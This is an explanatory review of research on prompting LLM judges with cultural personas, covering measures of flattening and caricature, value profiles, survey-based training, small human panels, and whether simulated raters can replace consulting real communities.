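*Cultural Divergence Preservation* proposes a measure of how much simulated countries differ from one another, compared with real ones. For each question, it averages the countries' answer distributions to find a common centre, with every country counting equally. It then takes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each country and the centre, and averages over countries and questions. Dividing the result for simulated countries by the result for real ones gives the score:

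score = average divergence of simulated countries / average divergence of real countries

A score below 100% indicates flattening between countries, and a score above 100% indicates caricature.

In this example, one country splits 60/40 on a yes-or-no question and another splits 40/60, with the centre at 50/50. The divergence between the first country and the centre is the entropy of their average, 55/45, minus the mean of their two entropies. Entropy is 1 when answers divide evenly and 0 when they are unanimous. The entropy of the average is 0.9928 and the mean of the two entropies is 0.9855, so the divergence is 0.0073. The other country has the same divergence by symmetry. The table compares these real countries with three invented simulations.

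| | Country A | Country B | Average divergence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real countries | 60/40 | 40/60 | 0.0073 | |
| Wider gap | 70/30 | 30/70 | 0.0303 | 415% |
| Countries swapped | 40/60 | 60/40 | 0.0073 | 100% |
| Unanimous countries | 100/0 | 0/100 | 0.3113 | about 4,260% |

In the first simulation, the gap between the countries is twice the real one, but the score is about four times as high because the measure grows roughly with the square of the gap. Real survey data showed the same pattern. When the researchers moved each country's answers a fifth of the way toward the centre, leaving 80% of the gap, the score for the values questions fell to 62%, close to the square of 0.8 (0.64). Reading 415% as a cultural difference four times too large therefore overestimates the error.

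The researchers used six World Values Survey questions in six countries and a 50-item personality test in three. Four open-weight models simulated 300 people per country with each of three methods. One method used plain prompts with Tao and colleagues' "average human being" wording, and another used detailed profiles that listed demographics, personality, beliefs, social life and habits. The table gives the scores for these two methods.

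| Model | Values, plain prompt | Values, detailed profiles | Personality, plain prompt | Personality, detailed profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 289% | 16% | 389% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 461% | 28% | 384% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 439% | 27% | 501% | 31% |
| Llama-2-13B | 184% | 14% | 265% | 59% |

Plain prompts produced caricature in every case, scoring 184% to 501%. Detailed profiles produced flattening, scoring 14% to 59%. The third method, which expanded one-line descriptions into characters, scored 44% to 99%.

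Detailed profiles nonetheless often fitted the individual countries best, with the lowest earth mover's distance from the real answers in seven of the eight combinations of model and survey. Real countries are so close to the common centre that ignoring their differences adds little error to a simulation. Giving every country the same central distribution would produce a divergence of only 0.022 from the real answers on values, while the models' typical error was more than ten times as large. A researcher who chose the method with the best fit could therefore easily choose the one that nearly removed the differences between countries.

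Plain prompts may score high because their answers vary too little within each country, rather than because the models have exaggerated ideas about each country. As the last row of the worked example shows, a model that always returned each country's majority answer would be right about both majorities but would score over 4,000%. Plain prompting repeats the same prompt 300 times per country, so its answers probably bunch together in a similar way. The scores are even more misleading on a rating scale, because Jensen–Shannon divergence ignores the order of the options. If all simulated Koreans gave the email a 4 and all simulated Americans gave it a 3, the divergence would be the same as if they had given it a 5 and a 1.

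Because the measure ignores order, it also ignores direction. The swapped countries in the example score 100%, although each has the other's opinions. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* acknowledges this and suggests also checking whether the simulation puts the countries in the right order.

The low scores for detailed profiles also need careful interpretation. The researchers drew attributes from the same list for every country without adjusting for how common each one is there, so any mixture of religion, education and politics was as likely in simulated Kenya as in simulated Australia. Even a model that understood every profile perfectly might make the countries look too much alike. The results are a reason to be wary of profiles built this way rather than of detailed profiles in general.

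Human differences in personality between countries are also very small. *Personality traits across countries* found that country explained only 1.8% of the variance in personality traits on average. The personality scores divide by the human difference, so a small excess in the simulation becomes a large percentage.

### Is there a shared view to reproduce?

A country's average answer can represent a view that most people share or a midpoint that few of them hold. Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, helps tell these cases apart. It measures how strongly each person's answers to a set of questions correlate with every other person's. If one shared pattern explains much of this agreement, the group has a consensus. The method then estimates the consensus answers by giving more weight to people whose answers fit the pattern. The theory's term for this fit is "cultural competence",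 but someone who scores low may know the culture well and disagree with it.

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the method to people and models in ten countries, using twelve groups of questions from the World Values Survey. They measured how often the models' consensus answers matched people's, and tested whether one pattern explained more of the agreement among models than among people. In five ethnically diverse countries, the models matched all the human consensus answers on religion but agreed with one another more strongly than people did, which Pothugunta and Lalor call consensus inflation. The models also showed consensus inflation on science and technology, but there they matched only 36% of the human consensus answers.

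Excess agreement appeared in ten of the twelve groups of questions in the diverse countries and eight of twelve in the five more homogeneous ones. In the homogeneous countries, the models' answers on happiness and well-being agreed much less than people's did and matched only 36% of the consensus answers.

The simulated population for each country consisted of ten models answering six versions of the prompt, all at temperature 0. The prompts did not give each simulated citizen a different life, so the spread reflects differences between models and wordings. These figures therefore do not directly measure flattening by a single judge. The models may agree strongly just because they learned from similar texts. The method would still suit judges well. Applying it to the French raters of AI behaviour could show whether they shared any standard for a French persona to reproduce.

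### What a test of judges would need

Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys, in which a simulated person reports values or traits. In the few results from judging, personas understated a large difference between groups and overstated a small one. We therefore can't infer from the surveys whether a cultural persona will understate or overstate group differences in a judge's ratings.

To test whether personas reproduce variation within and between cultures, researchers would need people from several cultures to rate the same items, and an LLM judge to rate those items with a separate persona for each person. They could then compare the personas with the people on the spread of ratings within each culture and on the gap between cultures for each item, including which culture rated it higher. They would also need to repeat the ratings with both the people and the personas.

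The judge's use of the scale also matters, because a judge that avoids low scores will narrow both the spread within cultures and the gap between them, whatever it has learned about either. Dividing the gap by the spread partly solves this, since even compression of the whole scale shrinks both by the same proportion. If real Koreans and Americans differ by 0.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and the personas differ by 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the ratio is 0.5 in both cases. A hard floor at 3 would still distort the ratio, because it changes only some of the ratings.

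Small pools of raters can seriously inflate the divergence measure. If every country split exactly 50/50 on a yes-or-no question, panels of five people would differ from that split by about 0.047 on average, through chance alone. That is more than six times the real divergence in the worked example. With panels of 20, the figure would be about 0.009. Even a perfect judge would therefore seem to have flattened the differences between countries, as with the five-person panels in the twelve-country study. Adding items wouldn't help, because divergence is never negative and chance can only increase it. Differences between average ratings are safer with small pools, since chance makes some too high and others too low, and these errors tend to cancel over many items.

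## Richer personas, examples and training

The persona "You are a Korean person" gives a judge almost no information about how a particular reader would take the engineer's email. Researchers have tried to add to this by rewording the persona, describing a person's values, training the model on survey answers and showing it a person's past ratings. They have also let judges decline to answer when unsure. All of these methods except rewording need human data. Most of the evidence on values and training again comes from surveys, while the studies of past ratings used tasks much like a judge's.

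### Changing the wording

Lutz and colleagues combined the direct, third-person and interview formats with three ways of indicating the group: a label, a title and surname, and wording that resembles a form ("a person of gender 'female'"). Five instruction-tuned models described themselves as members of 15 groups defined by ethnicity and gender. The researchers counted the words that a model used significantly more often for one group than for White or male personas, reasoning that ethnicity and gender reveal little about how real people describe themselves. Interviews and surnames produced the fewest such words in all five models. When an English prompt used a label to tell Gemma 3 27B to think of a Hispanic person, the model wrote 69.5% of its self-descriptions in another language, but none when the prompt used a surname or the interview format.

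Wording mattered less when the models answered 100 American opinion questions. Lutz and colleagues measured the earth mover's distance between each model's answers and the group's. Random answers had a distance of 0.25. For the best model, OLMo 2 7B, the interview format reduced the distance from 0.14 to 0.12 with a label, but it stayed at 0.14 with a surname. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did worse than random answers, probably because they put nearly all their probability on one option. Llama was good at picking the majority view, but in 88% of cases it gave a single answer a probability above 0.999. The choice of model therefore affected the match much more than the wording did.

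The benefit of the interview format doesn't seem to carry over to judging. When Occhipinti and colleagues put their personas in interview form, the instruction-tuned models matched all sixteen groups' ratings less closely. Abels and colleagues tried more than a dozen wordings of the instruction given with a country persona, including one that asked for a prediction instead of role-play, and found only modest differences in accuracy on survey questions. Surnames are also a risky way to indicate a persona's country. A Ms. Kim may live in Seoul or Los Angeles, and models in Lutz and colleagues' study occasionally mistook surnames associated with Black Americans for French ones. Testing a few wordings against human ratings takes little effort, but a new wording is unlikely to fix a poor judge.

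### Describing values

Abels and colleagues replaced the country's typical person with a sample of real people's values. Their method has five steps:

1. Take the ten World Values Survey questions behind the cultural map.
2. Have an LLM write a one-sentence description, starting with "You", of a person who gave each possible answer.
3. Draw real respondents from the country's survey sample and turn each one's ten answers into a persona made of the matching sentences.
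4. Put a new question to the model once per persona, record the probability of each answer, and average these probabilities over the personas.
5. Widen the predicted distribution to match the spread of human answers.

The descriptions need hedges so that they don't imply too much. For instance, a person who opposes homosexuality isn't necessarily conservative about everything else. Leaving out such hedges led to larger errors. Which of two LLMs wrote the descriptions made no significant difference.

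The researchers tested the method on 35 other survey questions with 12 models and ten countries. They measured error as the distance between the predicted and real national averages, relative to the length of the scale. Value personas produced less error than country prompts for most combinations of model and country. Error fell most for countries such as Ghana, which narrowed the gap in error with the United Kingdom. Value personas also did better than demographic personas and prompts that listed the respondent's survey answers without turning them into sentences. Adding nationality to the value descriptions made only a modest difference, so the descriptions apparently already contained much of the information that the country's name would have added. Relatively few personas were enough to get most of the benefit.

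The predicted answers still varied too little, which is why the method needs its last step. Raising the temperature adds spread but tends to pull the average toward the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues therefore add a term that restores the average:

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × e^(βrₖ)

Here pₖ is the original probability of option k, rₖ is that option's value on the scale, and qₖ is the corrected probability. The temperature T flattens the distribution, then β shifts probability toward higher or lower values until the average returns to its original level. The invented example below shows the effect on a judge's probabilities for one ready meal.

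| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0% | 4.0% | 15.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% | 3.94 | 0.77 |
| Temperature of 2 | 5.2% | 10.5% | 20.3% | 40.6% | 23.4% | 3.66 | 1.10 |
| Temperature of 2, average restored | 2.6% | 6.6% | 16.6% | 42.6% | 31.6% | 3.94 | 0.99 |

The researchers chose T for each question using the human answers to all the other questions. The corrected distributions came much closer to the human ones. The error in the national averages stayed the same because the correction holds each average fixed. Like any added randomness, the correction doesn't identify who disagrees.

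Value personas keep each country's real mix of values, unlike the detailed profiles that nearly removed the differences between countries. But Abels and colleagues tested them only on surveys, where the questions being predicted can be close to those used to build the personas. A person's view of homosexuality helps predict whether she thinks divorce is justifiable, but is a poor guide to how rude she finds an email. Even within the survey, information about whether people put self-expression before material security improved predictions for Japan and Sweden but worsened them for Colombia and Puerto Rico. A researcher could give a judge these personas using existing survey answers, without recruiting anyone, but would still need human ratings to find out whether they help.

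### Training on survey answers

Researchers can also train a model to predict a group's answers, instead of describing the group's values in the prompt. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,012 people's answers to 214 World Values Survey questions in Singapore. Each persona was a typical Singaporean from a subgroup, such as Chinese Buddhists, and the correct answer was the subgroup's most common answer. The researchers trained seven open models on 50 subgroups, such as Buddhists or Malay women, and then tested the models on 48 new combinations of age, ethnicity and religion.

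Training raised average accuracy on the new combinations from 45.0% to 62.4%. The best model after training, Sailor2 8B, went from 35.6% to 72.0%, while GPT-4.1 scored 57.4% without training. Tan and colleagues conclude that the models learned to build a persona from its parts.

The test was easier than it sounds, however, because the new subgroups often contained almost the same people as the old ones. Of the 525 Buddhists in the survey, 517 also belonged to the new subgroup of Chinese Buddhists, and 227 of the 236 Malays were Malay Muslims. The questions were also the same in training and testing, and for 49 of the 214, every subgroup had the same most common answer. A model could therefore do well by repeating the usual Singaporean answer to each question, with a few adjustments for religion or age. To show that a model has learned how a subgroup thinks, researchers would need to test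 it on new questions and compare it with a model that always gives the most common national answer.

Before training, the models did better for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas than for others. Tan and colleagues report that training narrowed the gap in accuracy between the best and worst subgroups but widened the gap in error size. They measure both gaps as proportions, dividing the first by the highest accuracy and the second by the largest error. The table shows how much this choice affects the results for age and ethnicity subgroups, averaged over the seven models. The gaps in the table are calculated from the published averages.

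| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, worst and best subgroup | 38.1%, 48.9% | 55.2%, 67.7% |
| Gap in accuracy | 10.8 points | 12.5 points |
| Gap as a share of the best accuracy | 22% | 18% |
| Error, best and worst subgroup | 0.232, 0.313 | 0.145, 0.215 |
| Gap in error | 0.081 | 0.070 |
| Gap as a share of the largest error | 26% | 33% |

Measured in points, the gap in accuracy grew and the gap in error shrank, though the proportions suggest the opposite. Every subgroup improved, but Malays aged 55 to 64 gained the least in accuracy and ended with the worst results on both measures.

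Training toward the most common answer also teaches a model to ignore minorities within a subgroup. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which fits the loss of spread Ziaei found after survey training. Tan and colleagues did not use the trained models as judges, but they had them answer the survey questions in conversation, and an untrained Mistral model judged these answers against GPT-4.1's. The share of comparisons that the trained models won on expressing the right values rose by only 2.2 percentage points on average.

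To check the Mistral judge, three Singaporeans or long-term residents assessed 100 of the comparisons. The judge agreed with them fairly well on which answer better expressed the subgroup's values (weighted kappa 0.631), but much less on which answer sounded more like the persona (0.318). The humans reached only 0.388 with one another on the second question, so most of the shortfall reflects how hard it is to agree about authenticity. A judge can more easily check an answer against a known survey result than decide whether it sounds like a Malay woman in her fifties.

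### A rater's own past ratings

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on ratings of texts, a task closer to judging. The data contained 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people on five tasks, including offensiveness, politeness and the safety of conversations with AI systems. Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both.

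When the model predicted new ratings by people in its training data, demographic attributes helped somewhat, but the rater's ID number helped much more. Adding attributes to the ID number gave no substantial further benefit. An ID number such as 72 contains no information about the person, so the model must have learned how rater 72 tends to rate. For raters who weren't in the training data, both the ID number and the attributes gave at most a negligible improvement over the text alone.

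Orlikowski and colleagues found that the improvement from adding attributes came mostly from raters with a unique combination of them, such as the only Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree. There was no consistent gain for common combinations. The model had apparently used the attributes to recognise individuals, without learning much about how groups rate. Researchers who train and test a cultural judge on the same few raters could likewise conclude that it has learned Korean taste when it has only memorised how five Koreans rate.

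All these raters were in the United States, so the study didn't compare countries, and national culture might be more informative than the attributes it used. Raters had also supplied about 40 to 50 ratings each on four of the tasks and nearly 350 on the safety task, which is a lot to ask of every new rater.

A new rater can still provide a few ratings for the prompt. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested this on people whose ratings were not in the training data. They trained Gemma 2 9B to predict a person's next rating from that person's past ratings, from a description of their values or from their demographic attributes. Gemini 1.5 Pro inferred the values from the past ratings and wrote a profile with phrases such as "High tolerance for offensive language".

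They measured the value of this information by how much it raised the probability the model gave to the rating the person chose. If the probability rises from 0.4 without the information to 0.5 with it, the gain is log₂(0.5/0.4), or about 0.32 bits. Past ratings helped most, and value profiles kept more than 70% of that benefit on all four large datasets. Demographic attributes generally added little, except in a survey of American political opinions, where knowing a person's politics was very useful.

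The result most relevant to cultural personas comes from DICES, a dataset in which 160 people rated the toxicity of conversations. Grouping the raters into two value profiles predicted their ratings better than grouping them by country. The two groups differed mainly in how sensitive they were to toxic language, and when the researchers made four groups, each demographic category was spread almost evenly across them. The comparison somewhat favours the profiles, because assigning a person to a profile requires some of her ratings, while grouping her by country does not. A profile label such as "high tolerance" may also describe how a rater uses the scale as much as what she values. Either kind of information is useful to a judge, though. Knowing that a Korean reader is generally strict about email may improve a prediction more than knowing that she is Korean.

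These findings seem to conflict with two earlier ones. In Abels and colleagues' study, sentences about a person's values worked better than a list of that person's answers. In VOIR DIRE, scored examples didn't bring the judges closer to American raters. But Sorensen and colleagues trained their model to use examples, which neither of the other studies did. The VOIR DIRE examples also showed a group's scores rather than one person's. Demographic labels may still help, since combining them with value profiles generally gave the best predictions.

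### Letting the judge decline

People could rate the items an LLM judge is likely to get wrong, if the judge's stated certainty helps identify them. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) tested models on predicting a described person's preferences. Agreement with the real preferences was low overall, but when the models also stated how certain they were, agreement was above 80% on the two-way choices with the highest stated certainty.

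Later work suggests that a separate program should decide when the judge abstains. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models often state their confidence fairly accurately but mostly fail to act on it. They kept answering even when wrong answers carried heavy penalties, and lost far more than they would have if a program had withheld their low-confidence answers. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human-labeled examples to set the threshold for withholding a verdict, so that the rate of wrong verdicts stays below a chosen limit with high probability. Its judge searches the web when unsure and abstains if it is still unsure afterward. However, this judge decides whether answers are correct and has no persona.

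Letting a judge abstain could hide how little it knows about a culture. Suppose Koreans and Americans rate 80 of 100 emails alike and differ on the other 20. A judge that knows nothing about Korea could rate the 80 correctly, abstain on the 20 and make no errors on the emails it rated. Its uncertainty may also be appropriate where Koreans themselves disagree. Researchers should therefore report which items the judge skipped, and measure its agreement separately on items the two cultures rate differently.

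### A small panel from each culture

Researchers still need human ratings with all of these methods, but they can combine the methods with a modest number of ratings. Suppose a company wants to know how rude Koreans would find 5,000 work emails. It recruits 20 people in South Korea and 20 in the United States, and both panels rate the same 200 emails, drawn at random from the 5,000. The judge rates all 5,000 with no persona, with a placebo and with each persona the company is considering.

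The company uses 100 of the 200 emails to choose a persona and set any threshold for abstaining. It keeps the other 100 to check and correct the chosen judge. On these, a Korean persona should match the Korean panel better than the placebo does, and better than it matches the American panel, especially where the panels disagree.

The panel can then correct the judge's overall average:

corrected average = judge's average on all emails + average of (panel's rating − judge's rating) on the 100 emails

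If the judge's ratings average 3.8 across all 5,000 emails, and the panel rates the 100 emails 0.5 lower than the judge on average, the corrected average is 3.3. If the difference between panel and judge has a standard deviation of 0.8 across emails, the standard error from rating only 100 emails is 0.8/√100, or 0.08. If the panel's own ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the company would need the panel to rate 225 emails to be as precise without the judge. If the standard deviation of the difference were more than 1.2, the corrected average would be less precise than the average of the panel's ratings alone.

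That calculation treats the 20 raters as if they were the whole population of South Korea. If individual South Koreans' average ratings vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, choosing 20 people at random adds a standard error of about 0.11, and choosing five adds 0.22. Having the same people rate more emails doesn't reduce this part of the error.

A panel of young city-dwellers also differs from the country's population in ways that adding more of them wouldn't fix. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) combines persona ratings with human ones to address cases where the human raters or the rated items differ from those the researchers care about. In general, a doubly robust method uses one model to predict the missing ratings and another to reweight the sample, and its estimate is sound if either model is good enough. This might correct for having too few older people on the panel, but reweighting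 can't help if there are none.

The panelists' ratings can also serve as examples for individual personas. The judge could then predict how each of the 20 panelists would rate the remaining emails, and the 100 held-back emails could be used to check those predictions. This would cover more emails, but the ratings would still represent only these 20 Koreans.

Even a small panel can reveal a large general error. The judges' error of about 40 points out of 100 on the Xichangana stories would have been obvious after a few of them. Rare reactions are much harder to detect. If one Korean in ten would find an email insulting, a random panel of 20 has a 12% chance of including no such person. The correction applies only to emails like those in the sample and to the model and prompt that produced the scores. When the company changes the model, it can run the new one on the same 200 emails without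 paying the raters again. But if it keeps choosing whichever model or prompt does best on the held-back emails, those emails stop being a fair check and it needs new ratings.

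## Whether an accurate simulation can replace the raters

Suppose a judge with a Korean persona scored emails so much like Korean readers that nobody could tell the two sets of ratings apart. A company could then predict how rude Koreans would find an email without asking any of them. Even a perfectly accurate prediction would not amount to consulting Koreans, because consulting people means asking them and giving their answers some influence over what happens next.

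### The case for substitution

The case for replacing raters with a model rests on three premises:

1. Many uses of ratings need only a group's average.
2. An average is easier to estimate than any one member's view.
3. The realistic alternative to a model is often a few raters, or raters from outside the group.

If these hold, the model is the better choice whenever it comes closer to the average than those few raters would. Some uses clearly need only an average, such as choosing ready meals for Chengdu or checking whether a chatbot's new version sounds ruder to Koreans than the old one.

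There is good evidence from the United States that averages are easier to estimate. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 Americans' ratings of 555 combinations of behaviour and place, such as laughing at a job interview. Each combination had about 40 ratings on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9. GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating Americans would give each combination. Its estimates explained 89% of the variance in the real averages and were closer to them, on average, than any participant's own ratings. Three later models beat between 96.0% and 98.7% of participants.

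The participants gave their own opinions and did not try to guess the average, so a person who found reading in church entirely appropriate wasn't making a mistake. But a researcher who can afford only one rater per item gets only one person's opinion, and here the model predicted the average better than one person's opinion did.

The models still made some large errors. GPT-4.5 put reading in church at 2.73, while the real average was 6.43. The models' errors were also correlated, so averaging several models would leave much of the error. Accuracy in the United States doesn't guarantee accuracy elsewhere. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) uses ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies and reports that models make societies look more alike than they are.

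### When a model estimates a group's view better than people do

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, compared models with the raters a researcher might realistically recruit. Their target is the share of a group that would call a comment toxic. One can estimate it by asking members for their own verdicts, or by asking someone to guess the share. The guesser can be a member, an outsider or a model. When researchers average k guesses, the expected squared error is

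error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Here μ is the guessers' shared bias, V is how much single guesses vary around their mean, and γ is the correlation between guessers' deviations from that mean. Only the last term shrinks as k grows. A model's guesses vary little, so it can have the lower error when k is small, even with some bias.

If researchers draw group members at random, the average of k members' verdicts is unbiased and has an expected squared error of V/k. V is large when the group disagrees. If 60% of women would call a comment toxic, V is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. One woman's verdict is then a worse estimate of that share than a model's guess that is 30 points off, which has a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09.

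In the main test, about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people in the United States judged whether each of 120 online comments was toxic. Separate raters guessed what percentage of a group would find each comment toxic. Models answered the same question, so they were predicting a group's opinions rather than answering as one of its members. Amin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models were more accurate when describing a group's opinions than when role-playing its members.

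For all three groups, one guess from any of the three GPT models in the main comparison was more accurate than one human guess. People tended to underestimate how many group members would object. Outsiders did worse than members, especially when women guessed men's views. One model guess about women's views was roughly as accurate as the average of three to five women's own verdicts.

That is a useful saving, but a modest standard of accuracy. On the comment that 60% of women would call toxic, the share among four women typically differs from 60% by about 24 points (the square root of 0.24/4). A model that is only as accurate as four women would be off by as much, while the share among 20 women would be off by about 11 points. All these errors are smaller on comments that people agree about more.

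Amin and colleagues also suggest why outsiders guess poorly. An outsider may picture the wrong mixture of people and then misjudge how those people would react. For instance, a man may know few of the women who object most to harassment and also assume that women share his tolerance for it. If each mistake lowers his guess by 10 points, the squared error is 0.2² = 0.04, twice the 0.02 that the two mistakes would add up to if they occurred separately. The researchers suggest that a model's two kinds of mistake are less likely to reinforce each other because they arise at different stages of training.

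Their evidence for this is indirect. Instruction tuning raised the size of Gemma 3 12B's average bias from 0.009 to 0.098 but cut the variance of its guesses from about 0.033 to 0.001, and tuned models had lower error on single guesses. So the lower variance that makes a simulated population too uniform can help a model estimate an average.

The advantage has limits. On the DICES conversations, error rose in all 16 models as the target group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. But several models had lower error for young men with little education than for young people in general, perhaps because more text reflects those men's views.

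A model can also estimate each group's average fairly well but miss how the groups differ. Amin and colleagues correlated the guessed and real differences between men and non-binary people across comments. The correlation reached 0.31 for human members' guesses, but was between 0.05 and 0.08 for three of the reasoning models. For differences between women and men, the best models did about as well as people.

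Letting a model reason before answering sometimes made its predictions worse. Qwen3 32B was asked what share of non-binary people would find a comment containing "MEN ARE TRASH" toxic. It reasoned that the comment attacked men, not non-binary people, and predicted 42%, but the real figure was 89%. Amin and colleagues call this criterion drift, in which the model starts by predicting how people react and ends up applying a definition of toxicity to the text.

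In the reasoning that Amin and colleagues inspected, the drift lowered the guesses. This helped Qwen3 8B, which had guessed 79% on average without reasoning when the real average was 63%, but hurt Qwen3 32B, which had guessed 61%. The inspection was preliminary, and they mention other work in which reasoning structured by psychological theory did help models predict a persona's answers. Still, a researcher should test a judge with and without reasoning before assuming that reasoning will bring it closer to the group.

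They conclude that models are likely to do better than people when the group is broad, the budget is small or the available raters are outsiders, while people are likely to do better when the group is specific and close-knit or rare in the training data. Many cultural groups meet conditions of both kinds. Xichangana speakers may be hard to recruit, which favours a model, but they appear in little training text, which favours people. The judges' scores for the Xichangana stories were around 40 points too high, so even one rater from the community would probably have been a better guide.

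### Would the objections survive perfect accuracy?

Better models would overcome some objections to replacing human raters, but not others. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviews sixteen papers and products that explored replacing human participants with models, most often to save time. It distinguishes practical obstacles, which technical progress might remove, from ways that replacing people conflicts with the reasons for involving them at all.

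Past agreement with human raters doesn't guarantee that a simulation will match them on new items or after norms change, which is a practical obstacle to replacing them. Agnew and colleagues point out that a model trained before 2018 would not have predicted how social media users' privacy concerns shifted after March of that year. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a slower change in views of ordinary behaviour.

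If perfect accuracy includes next year's emails, this objection disappears by definition. But the company could not know that its judge was still accurate without having people rate some of the new emails, though it might need far fewer raters.

An average also hides minorities within a culture, even if it is estimated perfectly. But an average of a thousand real ratings hides them just as well, so the problem is the choice to predict an average, not the use of a simulation. A judge that perfectly predicted each individual's ratings would not have this problem.

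Current models are far from simulating raters accurately. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) argues that models' answers match the views expected of a profile much more closely than real people's answers do. Those expected views may also be an outsider's idea of the group. Real members of a minority can also object when averaging hides their views.

People can explain a rating, dispute the question or refuse to answer. The Xichangana raters' low scores showed that the stories were poor, but the researchers learned about the hat and the Brazilian-sounding grammar from the raters' discussion. A simulation that perfectly predicted only the scores would provide none of this, but it could provide all of it if it perfectly predicted everything the raters would say.

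Suppose a Xichangana speaker refuses to score the stories because she thinks nobody should have written them in Portuguese. A model might correctly predict her refusal, but the prediction wouldn't deprive the researchers of any data. Agnew and colleagues list withholding data, opting out, expressing discontent and resisting among the powers that participants lose when models replace them. They add that a model won't report an unethical project to a regulator or a journalist. The qualitative researchers interviewed for *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024) also worried about the loss of participants' consent and agency.

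Agnew and colleagues also argue that researchers understand participants partly by imagining being in their place. In their example, an alien wanders into a laboratory and bumps a computer mouse, which records a 2 on a seven-point preference scale. The researcher has no reason to think that the alien preferred anything. The same doubt about a model's answers is a serious problem for anyone who treats them as a new source of insight into people. It matters less for a judge that only forecasts ratings, because a forecast can be reliable even if the model has no preferences. Researchers still need to talk to people to understand what the human ratings mean.

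The remaining objection is that consulting people has value apart from the scores they give. Haraway (1988) offers one argument for this in *Situated Knowledges*, an essay on feminism and scientific objectivity. She calls the claim to see "everything from nowhere" a god trick. She argues that knowledge always comes from a particular position, and that people who state their position can be held accountable for their claims. She also warns against appropriating the views of less powerful people while claiming to see from their position. An LLM judge prompted to score first as a Korean and then as a Kenyan is open to both criticisms.

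But Haraway doesn't claim that belonging to a group guarantees insight, and she accepts that instruments extend what people can see. Her argument allows for simulation if its makers say which model, prompt and raters' data were used to produce a score and take responsibility for the simulation's errors. But she also describes knowledge as a "power-sensitive conversation" in which the people studied are agents, not a resource. Past raters whose data went into a simulation have no part in that conversation, however accurately the simulation predicts their ratings.

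This objection applies even if the simulation is perfectly accurate. A forecaster who correctly predicted every vote in a referendum would still have no authority to declare the result, because the result is binding only if people actually vote.

But most paid raters have no such authority to lose. The non-binary participants in the toxicity study earned $1.40 for rating 24 comments, and this gave them no say in how a website moderates its users. Agnew and colleagues acknowledge that a lot of so-called participation is shallow. The loss from replacing raters is greatest where their answers could have changed a decision. Replacing them may also spare them from reading vile comments, even if the model isn't very accurate.

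A community might prefer to give up its role, but Agnew and colleagues say that researchers should ask its members whether they want to. A yes from a simulation wouldn't count as permission, even if most members would have agreed.

### Three uses

The case for a model is strongest when it chooses items for human review. Suppose the company has the judge read 5,000 emails and sends Korean readers the ones the judge predicts they will find very rude. The readers can correct the judge's mistakes about these emails, explain what is wrong with an email or say that rudeness isn't the problem. The main danger is an offensive email that the judge misses, so the readers should also see a random sample of the rest. To protect minorities, the company could select emails that even a few people might find insulting, rather than rely only on the average predicted rating. This arrangement fits the argument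 in *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) that simulations can complement human participants but not replace them.

A benchmark score needs stronger evidence because readers usually see only the final number. Simulated scores are defensible if the benchmark labels them as predictions and they have been checked against ratings by people from the group on similar items. For example, a benchmark could report that "a model predicts an average Korean rating of 4.2 for politeness", but "Koreans rated this chatbot 4.2 for politeness" would be false if only a model had rated it. The benchmark should also report who the human raters were, when they gave their ratings and how large the judge's errors were.

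The check also needs to be repeated as the systems being scored change. Training a chatbot to raise its simulated score may produce replies that the judge rates highly but Koreans don't, and developers can't detect this from old ratings.

Even an accurate simulation can't show that a community has approved a system. Suppose a health service wants to announce that Xichangana speakers approve of its AI-written diabetes stories. The existing judges scored the stories far too high, so a claim based on their scores would be badly wrong. A perfect judge would justify saying only that people would probably like the stories.

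Even a correct forecast of what people would say in a survey may not show what they would accept in practice. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out that agreeing to medical treatment has consequences for a person, whereas answering a survey question doesn't. Firms sell "synthetic audiences" that predict public reactions to proposals. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of public consultation in urban planning, cautions that the evidence doesn't show that these audiences reproduce the range of real people's preferences. In its own experiment, people could choose whether to talk to two AI agents about a planned project, and they averaged about five turns with one and eight with the other. The study uses their questions to find gaps in the information about the project.

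The health service could use a simulation to find likely complaints and improve the stories before showing them to anyone. But neither a simulation nor a small panel of paid raters could approve the stories on the community's behalf. For that, the service would have to ask people the community accepts as its representatives, and be willing to withdraw the stories if they said no.
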